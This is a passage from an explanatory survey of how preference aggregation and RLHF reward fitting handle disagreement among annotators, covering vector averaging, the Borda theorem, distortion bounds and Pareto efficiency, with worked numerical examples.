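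Other researchers use formulas that leave no choice of weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights by assuming that each person has a reference option, outside the menu, that is comparable with everyone else's. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) calculates unique weights using only people's preferences over gambles. Such a formula gives a developer a definite answer, but someone who would do better under a different formula can still ask why this one is fair.

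We could instead treat the comparison as a moral judgment. On this view, deciding that sparing Group 2 the full plan matters more than providing it to Group 1 is the same as deciding that Group 2's gain is larger. This seems an accurate description of what often happens, but it means that the average can't be an independent reason for the decision. A developer can at least calculate the target on several scales to find out whether the choice of scale matters. It does in this case, because declining, the full plan and the referral each win on one of the scales in the table above.

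### Averaging votes or preference vectors

*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* proposes averaging people's choices instead of their utilities, because averaging choices doesn't require a common scale. If Group 1 always chooses the full plan and Group 2 always declines, the result is the 55 to 45 lottery between those two answers. This lottery never selects the referral, which is everyone's second choice, and its average utility is lower than that of either the referral or declining.

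Another method is to average preference vectors, which are lists of numbers showing how much each person cares about each feature of an outcome. Suppose a self-driving car must choose between saving one extra life and saving people who are crossing legally. One person gives a weight of 3 to each life and 1 to legality, and another gives 1 to each life and 5 to legality. A vote between them would be tied. In their average vector, a life has a weight of 2 and legality has a weight of 3, so the car saves the people crossing legally.

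If every person's utility is a weighted sum of the features and the vectors share a common scale, averaging the vectors is the same as averaging the utilities. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* to compare the mean rule with rules based on votes. They prove that following a randomly chosen person can lose almost all of the achievable average utility when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

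This pattern did not appear in any of the four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and replies from language models. In the kidney and food data, people differed mostly in how strongly they cared, whereas in the other two they often wanted opposite things. In all four, the random method lost only a limited part of the achievable average utility. Among 2,387 people who had judged replies from language models, the mean rule also left some worse off than if the system had picked between the replies at random. These results depend on how well the length of a fitted vector captures strength of feeling, and a vector can also be long because the person chose consistently.

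### The Moral Machine

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known attempt to average preference vectors. It used 18,254,285 choices made by 1,303,778 people on Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups of characters it should sacrifice.

"A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making" describes each outcome with 23 numbers: whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, the number of each of 20 character types (such as a female doctor or a dog), and the total number of characters. It then fits 23 weights to each person, choosing those that make the person's choices most probable. The model closely resembles Bradley-Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. The paper averages the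 1.3 million weight vectors into one, so that a car could score its options in a split second without consulting a separate model for each person.

Noothigattu and colleagues chose the average partly for convenience. They wanted one model that would reproduce the population's full mixture of rankings, but had no straightforward way to calculate it. They matched utilities instead, and proved that the average vector gives the closest fit to the mean of everyone's modelled utilities.

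They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters once there is a single model of this type. The Borda count, Copeland's rule and any other rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will all accept the option with the highest score. However, the theorem applies only to the summary model, in which everyone's ranking is a noisy version of the same preferences. In the four-option example, voting rules disagree because two groups want different things. Replacing the groups with one average person makes the rules agree, but the averaging has already settled the dispute. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to a definition of "better" based on majority preference and finds that this definition selects the same option, but this too depends on how the preferences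 are modelled.

To test the average vector as a summary of the individual models, Noothigattu and colleagues used those models to rank the options in 3,000 test dilemmas and found the Borda winner of each. The average vector picked the same option 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten, so the two methods rarely gave different answers for this population. The test doesn't measure how well either method matches what people wanted, because it assumes the fitted individual models are correct.

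Those models were fitted to little data. In simulations with only ten features, 30 comparisons per person gave the right winner 84 per cent of the time, and 100 comparisons gave it 92 per cent of the time. The real participants made about 14 choices each, and the models had 23 features. With so few choices, many vectors can match all of a person's answers, and making a vector longer can keep improving the fit. A vector's length, and so its influence on the average, may then depend on details of the fitting procedure unrelated to how much the person cares.

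Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of data, and they question whether a car should consider gender or profession at all. They present the system as a proof of concept, for use only when every technical and legal way out of a dilemma has failed. They also suggest summarising the population with a few models instead of one. This would preserve more disagreement, but they note that someone would have to decide how to combine the models.

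### How minorities fare when vectors are averaged

A minority can lose most of its disputes even when there is a 98 per cent match with the Borda count. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies this possibility in a simplified population with a majority and a minority. Everyone in a group has the same vector, all vectors have length 1, and the dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction. Only the direction of the average vector matters, because its length doesn't affect which option scores higher.

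The angle between two vectors determines how often they disagree. Vectors at 90 degrees disagree about half of all dilemmas, and vectors at 180 degrees disagree about all of them. Let α be the minority's share of the population, φ the angle between the groups' vectors, and δ the angle between the majority's vector and the average. Then:

tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors, at an angle δ from the majority's. If the groups' vectors are an angle φ apart, the average matches the minority's preference in a fraction δ/φ of their disputes. For a minority of 40 per cent and φ = 90 degrees, tan δ is 0.4/0.6, so δ is about 33.7 degrees and the minority prevails in 33.7/90, or about 37 per cent, of disputes.

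| Angle between the groups | Share of dilemmas in dispute | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 39.8% | 9.7% |
| 90° | 50% | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| 150° | 83% | 25.5% | 2.3% |

The minority always gets less influence than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the two groups disagree more. When their vectors point in nearly opposite directions, most of the minority's vector cancels against part of the majority's, and what remains points mostly in the majority's direction.

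Part of this result comes from giving every vector the same length, which removes differences in how much people care. If the 40 per cent minority cared twice as much and its vector were twice as long, it would win 59 per cent of disputes at 90 degrees. A supporter of the mean rule could say that Feffer and colleagues tested averaging without its main advantage. But developers who don't trust the lengths of fitted vectors may well standardise them, and would then get the results in the table.

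Feffer and colleagues also considered what happens if the groups misreport their vectors to influence the average. They looked for a pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each group makes one fixed report and neither could do better by changing only its own. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average equal to the majority's true vector. The majority would have a reason to change its report if the average were anything else, so it wins every dispute in any such equilibrium.

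When a 40 per cent minority's vector is at 90 degrees to the majority's, the minority can do no better than report its true vector. The majority can turn its report 41.8 degrees from its true vector, away from the minority's, so that the average points exactly in the majority's true direction. The share of disputes the minority wins then falls from 37 per cent to zero.

When the angle between the groups is 150 degrees, no pure-strategy equilibrium exists. A 40 per cent minority can turn the average up to 41.8 degrees away from the majority's report, in either direction. When the groups are almost opposed, the majority can't guard against both directions, so one group always has a reason to change its report. Such an equilibrium exists only if the angle is less than 180 − arcsin(α/(1 − α)) degrees, which is about 138 degrees for this minority.

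This part of the analysis assumes that people report vectors directly and know the group sizes. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate. That seems doubtful for a website with 1.3 million participants, where one person's report barely moves the average, but an organised campaign could act as the model describes.

Feffer and colleagues discuss two replacements for the average. One takes the median of each number in the vectors. No one can gain by being the only person to misreport, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The other, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows that person's vector. It gives people no reason to lie and lets a 40 per cent minority win 40 per cent of disputes, though critics object that it leaves too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues think that better rules won't be enough,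 and that people with conflicting values also need ways to debate and reconcile them.

Counting the disputes each group wins can make random dictatorship look better for minorities than it is. Averaging gives each group more of the disputes it cares about most, so winning 37 per cent of disputes under averaging can be worth more than winning a random 40 per cent. The next table shows the average benefit to each group in the same model if everyone is honest. A group would score 1 if its own vector always applied and 0 if the car chose at random.

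| Angle | Method | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | Average vector | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 90° | Random dictatorship | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 150° | Average vector | 0.79 | −0.37 |
| 150° | Random dictatorship | 0.25 | −0.12 |

At 90 degrees, both groups do better with the average. At 150 degrees, the majority still does better with the average, but the minority does worse than it would under random dictatorship or if the car chose its action by coin toss.

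## What training on human comparisons computes

Many developers pool their annotators' comparisons, fit one Bradley-Terry reward function to them and train on the result, instead of choosing majority voting or averaging. In the four-option example, this makes the referral (C) the target, although a majority prefers the full plan (A) and declining (B) has the highest average utility. C comes first because a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to people who disagree ranks the options by Borda score, the share of comparisons an option wins against the others.

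### The Borda theorem

Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for a single prompt under idealised conditions. They assume the developer knows what share of the population prefers each answer in every pair of candidates, and can set each answer's score without affecting the others. The two answers in each comparison are drawn independently from the same pool of candidates. The best-fitting scores must be finite, which excludes cases such as an answer that never loses. Under these conditions, one answer gets a higher fitted score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

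The proof is short. The developer looks for the scores that minimise the total of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score makes no difference to the loss. If all candidates appear equally often, this condition for answer x is:

sum over all y of σ(r(x) − r(y)) = sum over all y of P(x preferred to y)

Here σ is the logistic function. The right-hand side is x's actual total of wins, counting each contest as the share of the population that prefers x. The left-hand side is the total the fitted model predicts. Each answer's contest with itself counts as half a win on both sides, so that every answer faces the same list of opponents. The model can therefore be wrong about individual contests, but it must match each answer's total. The left-hand side rises with r(x), so an answer with more wins needs a higher score.

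In the four-option example, the best-fitting scores are 1.92 for C, 1.80 for B, 1.52 for A and 0 for D. Each cell below gives the percentage of people who prefer the answer on the left, followed by the percentage the fitted model predicts.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Answer in full | – | 55 / 43 | 55 / 40 | 55 / 82 | 165 |
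| B. Decline | 45 / 57 | – | 45 / 47 | 100 / 86 | 190 |
| C. Information and a referral | 45 / 60 | 55 / 53 | – | 100 / 87 | 200 |
| D. Answer evasively | 45 / 18 | 0 / 14 | 0 / 13 | – | 45 |

The totals are the Borda points. The model predicts that 60 per cent of people prefer C to A, but only 45 per cent do. One score per answer can't represent a population in which A narrowly beats C but does far worse than C against D. The fitted model wrongly ranks C above A because this makes its predictions for the comparisons with D more accurate.

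Training then turns small differences in score into large differences in how often the system gives each answer. If all four answers start out equally likely and β, the strength of the training, is 10, the system gives C 75 per cent of the time, B 23 per cent and A about 1 per cent.

The key equation comes from Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and *Distributional Preference Learning* restated the theorem for RLHF.

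Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable options over those with intense or narrow-majority support. That is often attractive, and in the four-option example the rule comes close to the mean rule, since C averages 6.00 and B 6.15. Critics reply that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Real training meets the theorem's conditions only roughly. Changing one answer's score in a neural reward model also changes others, and annotators compare only a few of the possible pairs. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows, with a single voter, that the fitted model can even violate unanimity if the network is restricted enough. The theorem therefore describes the result that the training objective favours, which a particular reward model may not reach.

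### Sensitivity to the list of candidates

If a developer deletes the evasive answer (D) as a poor candidate, A becomes the Borda winner, as we saw with Arrow's theorem. After refitting, the same training step produces A, the full fasting plan, 75 per cent of the time, C 20 per cent and B 5 per cent. Before the deletion, the system mostly referred people to a doctor.

The ranking also depends on how often D appears. If A, B and C appear equally often, A comes first only when D makes up less than about 7 per cent of the candidates. A developer who filters out weak answers before showing pairs to annotators may therefore change the target.

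The comparison with voting becomes strained here because an election has a set of distinct candidates, whereas a language model has a vast space of possible outputs, and the model changes while the developer is still collecting data. An and Du credit this point to Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig.

Language models also tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose the list contains nine paraphrases of the full plan and one version of each other answer, and people split evenly between paraphrases. The full plan then has the highest Borda score. It also wins if the list has nine paraphrases of the referral instead, because each of them gets only half the votes against the other eight, while the full plan gets 55 per cent against all nine.

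In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that the standard method has this weakness in general. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very close to an existing one gives the two nearly equal scores and barely changes the other scores. The standard method fails this test even with unlimited data.

Their remedy weights each answer by how distinctive it is. The developer represents answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

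In their illustration, the space is a square, and candidates at three corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third candidate leaves the first two with 0.34 and 0.24. The third and its copy share the remaining 0.42, only slightly more than the third had alone.

Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions featuring romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions featuring art did. With the weighted fit, the rewards hardly changed. The test shows that the problem can occur, but the researchers built the dataset to produce it and draw no conclusion about how common it is.

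In the four-option example, weighting would make the nine paraphrases count as roughly one answer, which would put C back in first place. It wouldn't settle whether D belongs on the list, because D is a different answer. The result would depend on how much of the space lies nearest to D, which depends on how the developer measures similarity. The guarantee also assumes that people feel almost the same about answers that lie close together. Two fasting plans that differ only in the number of days might lie close together, yet one could be much more dangerous.

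*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitable weights in the loss can make the Bradley-Terry fit respect both unanimity and majority preferences. A developer who adjusts these weights is therefore choosing between aggregation rules, even if the change looks like a correction for unbalanced data.

### Why comparisons can't identify the highest average

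A developer who wants to use the mean rule could try to recover utilities from the comparisons. This works for one person who answers the same question many times, because under the Bradley-Terry model the developer can calculate how much more that person values x than y from how often they pick x.

It doesn't work for a crowd whose members each answer once. Consider two populations that choose between x and y:

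- In the first, everyone values y slightly more, by 0.24 units.
- In the second, 90 people in 100 value y more by 0.5 units, and the other ten value x more by 10 units.

In both populations, x wins 44 per cent of comparisons, but y's average utility is 0.24 higher than x's in the first and 0.55 lower in the second. Collecting more comparisons would make the 44 per cent estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show which option has the higher average utility.

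This happens because the logistic function is curved. Someone who values x 5 units more than the alternative already picks it over 99 per cent of the time, so raising the gap to 10 adds almost nothing to x's share of the vote. If choice probabilities rose linearly with the gap in utility, the average vote would determine the average gap. Halpern and colleagues explain that with any other link between utility and choice, two populations can produce the same votes but have different average gaps.

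Procaccia and colleagues prove a version of this for only two people and two answers. Whatever method a developer uses, some utilities make its estimate of the average arbitrarily inaccurate. In this case, the votes still show which answer has the higher average, but not by how much. With larger populations, as in the example above, even the order is uncertain.

Most people also choose fairly consistently on questions they care about. This makes the problem worse, because we can't tell how strongly someone feels from perfectly consistent choices.

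Linking several answers from the same person can help identify the mixture of types in a population. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identification needs rankings of three or more responses. The difference may lie in the assumptions, but both approaches require developers to record which judgments came from the same person. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

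### Distortion

A method that can't always find the best average utility may still come reasonably close. Its distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility it delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the method delivers half the best achievable average utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated this ratio for the main training methods. They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

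P(a person prefers x to y) = σ(η × (u(x) − u(y)))

The Bradley-Terry temperature is written η. Despite the name, a higher temperature means more consistent choices. At η = 4.6, someone choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the worst answer 1 per cent of the time.

If each person makes one comparison and there are many candidate answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

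(η / 2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

which is close to η/2 unless η is small. The next table compares this floor with the upper limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for RLHF when nothing keeps the system close to its starting model.

| Temperature η | Chance of picking the worst answer over the best | Floor for any method | Upper limit for unconstrained RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
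| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof of the floor uses a population whose votes contain no information. On the 0 to 10 scale used earlier, suppose ten people in a hundred value one special answer at 10 and all the others at 0. The remaining ninety value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at about 0.48. At η = 4.6, the strong preferences of the ten balance the weak preferences of the ninety, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special answer averages 1.0 and the others 0.43, a ratio of about 2.3, but no method can identify the special answer from the comparisons.

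Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the floor remains even if the developer uses earlier results to choose the next pair to ask about. If people each make several comparisons, a method that links each person's comparisons might do better. Even then, the Borda count and maximal lotteries can't, because the floor still applies to any rule that seldom picks an answer that loses every head-to-head contest.

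Nash learning, which trains a system that no alternative beats on average in head-to-head votes, reaches the floor exactly. Even the system with the highest average utility can't beat it in the vote, so that system's lead in utility can't exceed what the curvature of the logistic function allows. The proof for RLHF has to allow for this gap twice, because it compares the Borda winner and the best answer with the other candidates instead of with each other, so its upper limit is the square of the floor. RLHF's true distortion may be lower than that limit, but at high temperatures it is at least about η, or twice the floor.

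Gölz and colleagues call 2.34 "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee", but it is still weak. In the four-option example the best average is 6.15, so the guarantee allows an average as low as 2.6 (6.15 divided by 2.34). The evasive answer averages 3.35, so the guarantee alone wouldn't prevent a method from choosing it, even though everyone considers it worse than two of the other answers.

Measured losses can be far smaller than the theoretical limit. Brodkey and colleagues used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to simulate one comparison from each person, assuming that people always chose the coffee they had rated higher. Under that assumption, the theoretical limit on distortion is infinite. They calculated distortion separately for six overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home, measuring each against the best single policy for that group. Nash learning had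 an average distortion of 1.28 for the group that fared worst.

That was worse than serving the four coffees at random, which scored 1.12. Nash learning raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups. A variant that could serve different coffees to different groups scored 1.08. The researchers had seen some of the data before choosing the groups, and coffee is an easy case for personalisation because nobody minds what other people drink.

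### The exponential result and the reply to it

RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues found that this penalty makes RLHF's worst case much worse. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with the temperature, while Nash learning's worst-case distortion stays at the lowest achievable level.

Their construction has three answers, here called x, y and z. The following numbers illustrate it at η = 4.6:

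| Answer | 95 people | 5 people | Average | Wins against z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2.2 | 0 | 2.1 | 5.0% |
| y | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 5.9% |
| z | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | – |

Nearly all comparisons involving x or y are against z. The five people who love y give it slightly more wins against z than x gets, so y receives the higher reward, even though x's average utility is four times as high. Comparisons between x and y would correct this, but there are too few to affect the fit. If the starting model almost never produces z, the limit on drift prevents training from making z common, and RLHF shifts the model from x towards y.

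*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to the gap between the answers in the comparison data and the answers the starting model gives. It shares an author, Haghtalab, with the paper it replies to. It measures the gap by B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its probability under the starting model. In a representative case, distortion is roughly proportional to η × B. If the two distributions match, distortion is of order η, the best any method can guarantee apart from a constant factor. The analysis covers RLHF with reward clipping, which limits extreme reward scores.

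The three-answer example supports the reply, because it requires an extraordinary mismatch between the starting model and the data. The reward for z is so high that training will raise z's share from any reasonable starting probability. For RLHF to give y nine times in ten, the starting model must produce z with a probability below one in a billion billion, even though z dominates the data.

A more moderate criticism still holds, because the floor applies to RLHF whatever data it uses. Matching the distributions therefore can't bring the guarantee below 2.34 at η = 4.6. According to the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, RLHF can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model when the distributions match. This is true for some populations, but the worst-case theorem shows only that RLHF's guarantee is within a constant factor of the best possible one. The constant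 matters, since RLHF's worst case is still at least about twice that of Nash learning at high temperatures.

Some mismatch between the compared answers and the model's own outputs is also normal. They start out closely matched if the developer collects fresh comparisons between the model's outputs, but not if the developer reuses a public dataset. MultiPref, for example, contains answers from six models, and a seventh may write quite differently.

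The results above assume that the two answers in a comparison are drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if some answers are paired unusually often, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any temperature. They raise this as a concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

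### Following a randomly drawn annotator

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF on pooled comparisons gives each person the same average utility as they would get from a lottery that, for each query, picks an annotator at random and does what that annotator would choose. This seems to contradict the Borda theorem. In the four-option example, the lottery result suggests a system that favours A over C 55 per cent of the time, whereas C ranks above A under the Borda theorem.

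The two results come from the same equation. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, and that the reward function uses the same features. For each feature, the best fit makes the predicted total across the chosen options equal to the actual total in the annotators' choices. People's average utility depends only on these totals, so it must be the same under the fitted model and the lottery. If each answer has just one feature, which no other answer shares, the totals are each answer's number of wins, and the equation becomes the one used to prove the Borda theorem.

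The results differ in what they assume about the finished system. The lottery result assumes that every query offers exactly two options, that the mix of queries is the same in training and in use, and that the system picks between the options with the probabilities the fitted scores imply. The Borda theorem is about the order of the scores, which determines what a system does when training pushes it hard towards the highest-scoring option.

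The first three rows of the table show average utilities for a system that has to choose one answer from a pair, with each of the six possible pairs coming up equally often. The last two rows show average utilities for a system that can choose any of the four answers.

| How the system chooses | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a pair: follow a random person | 5.85 | 5.54 | 5.71 |
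| From a pair: use the fitted probabilities | 5.85 | 5.54 | 5.71 |
| From a pair: always pick the higher score | 5.67 | 6.33 | 5.97 |
| From all four: always pick the highest score (C) | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| From all four: follow a random person (A or B) | 6.85 | 4.50 | 5.79 |

The first two rows match, although the fitted model picks C over A 60 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for a random person. Differences on other pairs offset this. For instance, the model picks A over D more often than people do. The equivalence no longer holds when the system always picks the higher-scoring answer or can choose from all four answers.

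Two results on distortion also appear to conflict because they measure utility differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random person can have unlimited distortion, while Gölz and colleagues give a finite limit for unconstrained RLHF. Gölz and colleagues measure utility from zero and cap it at a maximum. Wojtowicz and colleagues set no maximum and count only the gain over choosing between the options by coin toss. If a coin toss gives people an average utility of 5.00, a method delivers 5.02 and the best possible system delivers 5.20, the method's distortion is 1.04 measured from zero but 10 measured from the coin toss.

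The Borda theorem usually applies better to chatbots than the lottery result does. A chatbot writes its own reply instead of picking from a pair, and developers usually train it to favour high-scoring replies much more strongly than the annotators did. The lottery result fits systems that repeatedly choose between pairs of options like those in their training data, with some randomness remaining in their choices.

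## Pareto efficiency: what it rules out and what it leaves open

Majority voting, averaging and the Borda count pick different winners in the four-option example, but they all rank the evasive answer (D) last. Pareto efficiency explains why. It rules out an option if another is better for someone and worse for no one. D fails because declining (B) and the referral (C) are each better for both groups.

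The other three answers pass the Pareto test. The full plan (A) is Group 1's favourite, so any change from it makes Group 1 worse off. B is Group 2's favourite, so any change from it makes Group 2 worse off. C is neither group's favourite, but moving from C to A lowers each Group 2 member's score by six points, and moving from C to B lowers each Group 1 member's score by three. The test therefore rules out one answer and doesn't rank the rest.

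The Pareto rule also needs very little information. A developer can apply it knowing only how each person ranks the four answers, and multiplying all of Group 2's utilities by ten would not change the result. Arrow, who rejected comparisons of utility between people, could accept it.

A drawback of the Pareto rule is that one dissenter is enough to make an option efficient. If one person in the hundred liked the evasive answer best, D would be efficient too. In a large population, almost every option is efficient because unanimous preferences are rare. Suppose each person independently has a 95 per cent chance of preferring one answer to another. Five people will all prefer it 77 per cent of the time, but a hundred people will do so only 0.6 per cent of the time.

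### Mixing answers at random

The test becomes stricter if the system can choose between answers at random. Plot each answer as a point, with Group 1's utility first and Group 2's second: A is (10, 0), B is (3, 10), C is (6, 6) and D is (2, 5). Random mixtures fill in the lines and the area between these points. The Pareto frontier is the set of efficient points, which here consists of the lines from A to C and from C to B.

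C stays on the frontier because no mixture of A and B is at least as good for both groups. A system using only A and B would have to choose A three times in seven to give Group 1 an average of 6, which would leave Group 2 with 5.7. If C were worth less than about 5.88 to both groups, some mixture of A and B would be better for both, and C would no longer be on the frontier.

Every mixture of A and B is inefficient here. For example, following a randomly chosen person gives the groups 6.85 and 4.5, while choosing A 22 per cent of the time and C 78 per cent gives them 6.88 and 4.68. Both groups do better, so a developer who had planned to follow random people could make this change without choosing between the groups' interests.

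An efficient policy is not always better than an inefficient one. Always giving the full plan is efficient, but it leaves Group 2 with nothing and has a lower average utility than following a randomly chosen person.

### Every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum

If the system can mix policies at random, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi's theorem also arrives at a weighted sum, but it relies on premises about how society should rank gambles, while this result requires only that policies can be mixed. Critch and Russell prove it by noting that mixing makes the set of achievable utilities convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every point on the frontier therefore lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights. An earlier version of the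 work, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), specifies that the system makes its random choice once, at the start, and then keeps to the chosen policy.

In the four-option example, as we saw with Harsanyi's theorem, changing the weight on Group 2 can make A, B or C the winner, but never D. A, B and C are therefore all efficient, and each maximises a weighted sum, so neither property helps to decide between them. The choice depends on the weights, which efficiency does not determine.

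The weights can also fail to determine a single policy. At the weight where A and C tie, every mixture of the two ties with them, so a developer who wanted the system to give A 22 per cent of the time would have to specify that proportion some other way.

Without mixing, an efficient answer may not maximize any weighted sum. Suppose the referral, C, were worth 5.5 to everyone and the system always had to give the same answer. C would still be efficient, since switching to A or B would make one group worse off. But for any choice of weights, A or B would have a higher weighted sum than C, so a developer who searched for compromises by trying different weights would never find C.

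### The trouble with zero weights

If a group has a weight of zero, the system can choose an answer that is not Pareto efficient. Suppose a fifth answer gives the full plan along with the number of an eating disorder helpline. It is worth 10 to Group 1, the same as A, and 1 to Group 2. If Group 2 has a weight of zero, the two answers tie, and the system may give A even though the new answer is better for Group 2 and no worse for Group 1.

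Critch and Russell's lemma doesn't account for this case, because it allows zero weights while using the strict definition of efficiency. Critch's earlier version avoids the problem with a weaker definition, which excludes a policy only if another is better for everybody.

Strictly positive weights always produce an efficient result, but they can't always reach every efficient point. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two people share two goods, here called milk and bread. The first person cares only about milk. The second likes bread, and also gets utility equal to the square root of their share of the milk. Giving the first person all the milk and the second all the bread is efficient. But a square root rises very steeply from zero, so a tiny amount of milk adds far more to the second person's utility than it takes from the first's.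 Any positive weight on the second person, however small, therefore moves some milk to them.

Che and colleagues prove that a point is efficient exactly when it remains after a series of rounds. Each round maximises a weighted sum among the options still tied for best, and the last round must give everyone a positive weight. In the milk example, the first round gives weight only to the first person, and the second keeps the bread from going to waste. When the options are a finite list of answers and their random mixtures, the frontier has straight edges, and a single round with positive weights can reach every efficient point.

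### How training can overrule everyone

Pareto efficiency is a weak requirement, and the fitted scores meet it in the idealised setting of the Borda theorem, where every answer has its own score. If everyone prefers x to y, then anyone who prefers y to some third answer also prefers x to it, so x must have the higher Borda score.

Real reward models compute all their scores from one set of parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest version, a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that fitting such a model can reverse a unanimous preference, even if the developer knows every annotator's complete ranking. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and nearly every other convex (bowl-shaped) loss. Developers favour convex losses because they are easy to minimise.

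For example, suppose four answers, K to N, have ratings for detail and warmth. Seventy-five people value detail and care twice as much about warmth. The other 25 dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 75 | Value to the 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 90 | 60 | 210 | −90 |
| L | 50 | 60 | 170 | −50 |
| M | 10 | 20 | 50 | −10 |
| N | 9 | 21 | 51 | −9 |

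All 100 people prefer N to M, the 75 because it is warmer and the 25 because it is less detailed. The two groups disagree about every other pair. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model with these two features gives each point of detail a weight of about 0.0127 and each point of warmth about 0.0092. It therefore scores M (0.311) above N (0.307), even though everyone prefers N.

The model has only two weights with which to fit all six comparisons. Five of these involve large feature differences, so small changes in the weights affect their predicted probabilities a lot. M and N differ by one point on each feature, so getting their order right barely reduces the loss. Halpern and colleagues describe such a comparison as a "weak direction" in a problem that other comparisons dominate.

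The error in this example is tiny, since even with β at 10, training would raise the odds of M relative to N by only about 4 per cent. The counterexample of Ge and colleagues also relies on a pair with nearly identical features that everyone ranks the same way. Such failures may therefore often involve answers that hardly differ, though answers with similar features can still have very different consequences for a user.

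Copeland's rule respects unanimity when scores are unrestricted, but Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule based only on the majority's verdict on each pair can violate it. Such a linear rule treats a 51 to 49 vote the same as a unanimous one. When the features make the majority's ranking impossible to reproduce, the rule has to reverse the majority's verdict on some pair, and in some population everyone agrees on that pair.

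Ge and colleagues also offer a rule that satisfies Pareto efficiency. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some set of weights can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. In the example it returns K, L, N, M, which is the ranking of the 75. The rule assumes that a linear function can reproduce each person's own ranking, and using it would change ordinary training much more than changing the loss would.

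### Larger models and more balanced data

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee unanimity. Unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters. The failure gets harder to construct as the model becomes more flexible, and their example needs 8 answers for polynomials of degree two and 14 for degree three. But a language model can produce an enormous number of answers, so a larger reward model may not prevent the failure. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

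Changing the data worked better. Each comparison has a direction, which shows how the features of the two answers differ, and a length, which shows by how much. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, provided at least two annotators have different values. The guarantee extends to pairs that nobody has compared. Covering all directions evenly is not enough if the lengths differ.

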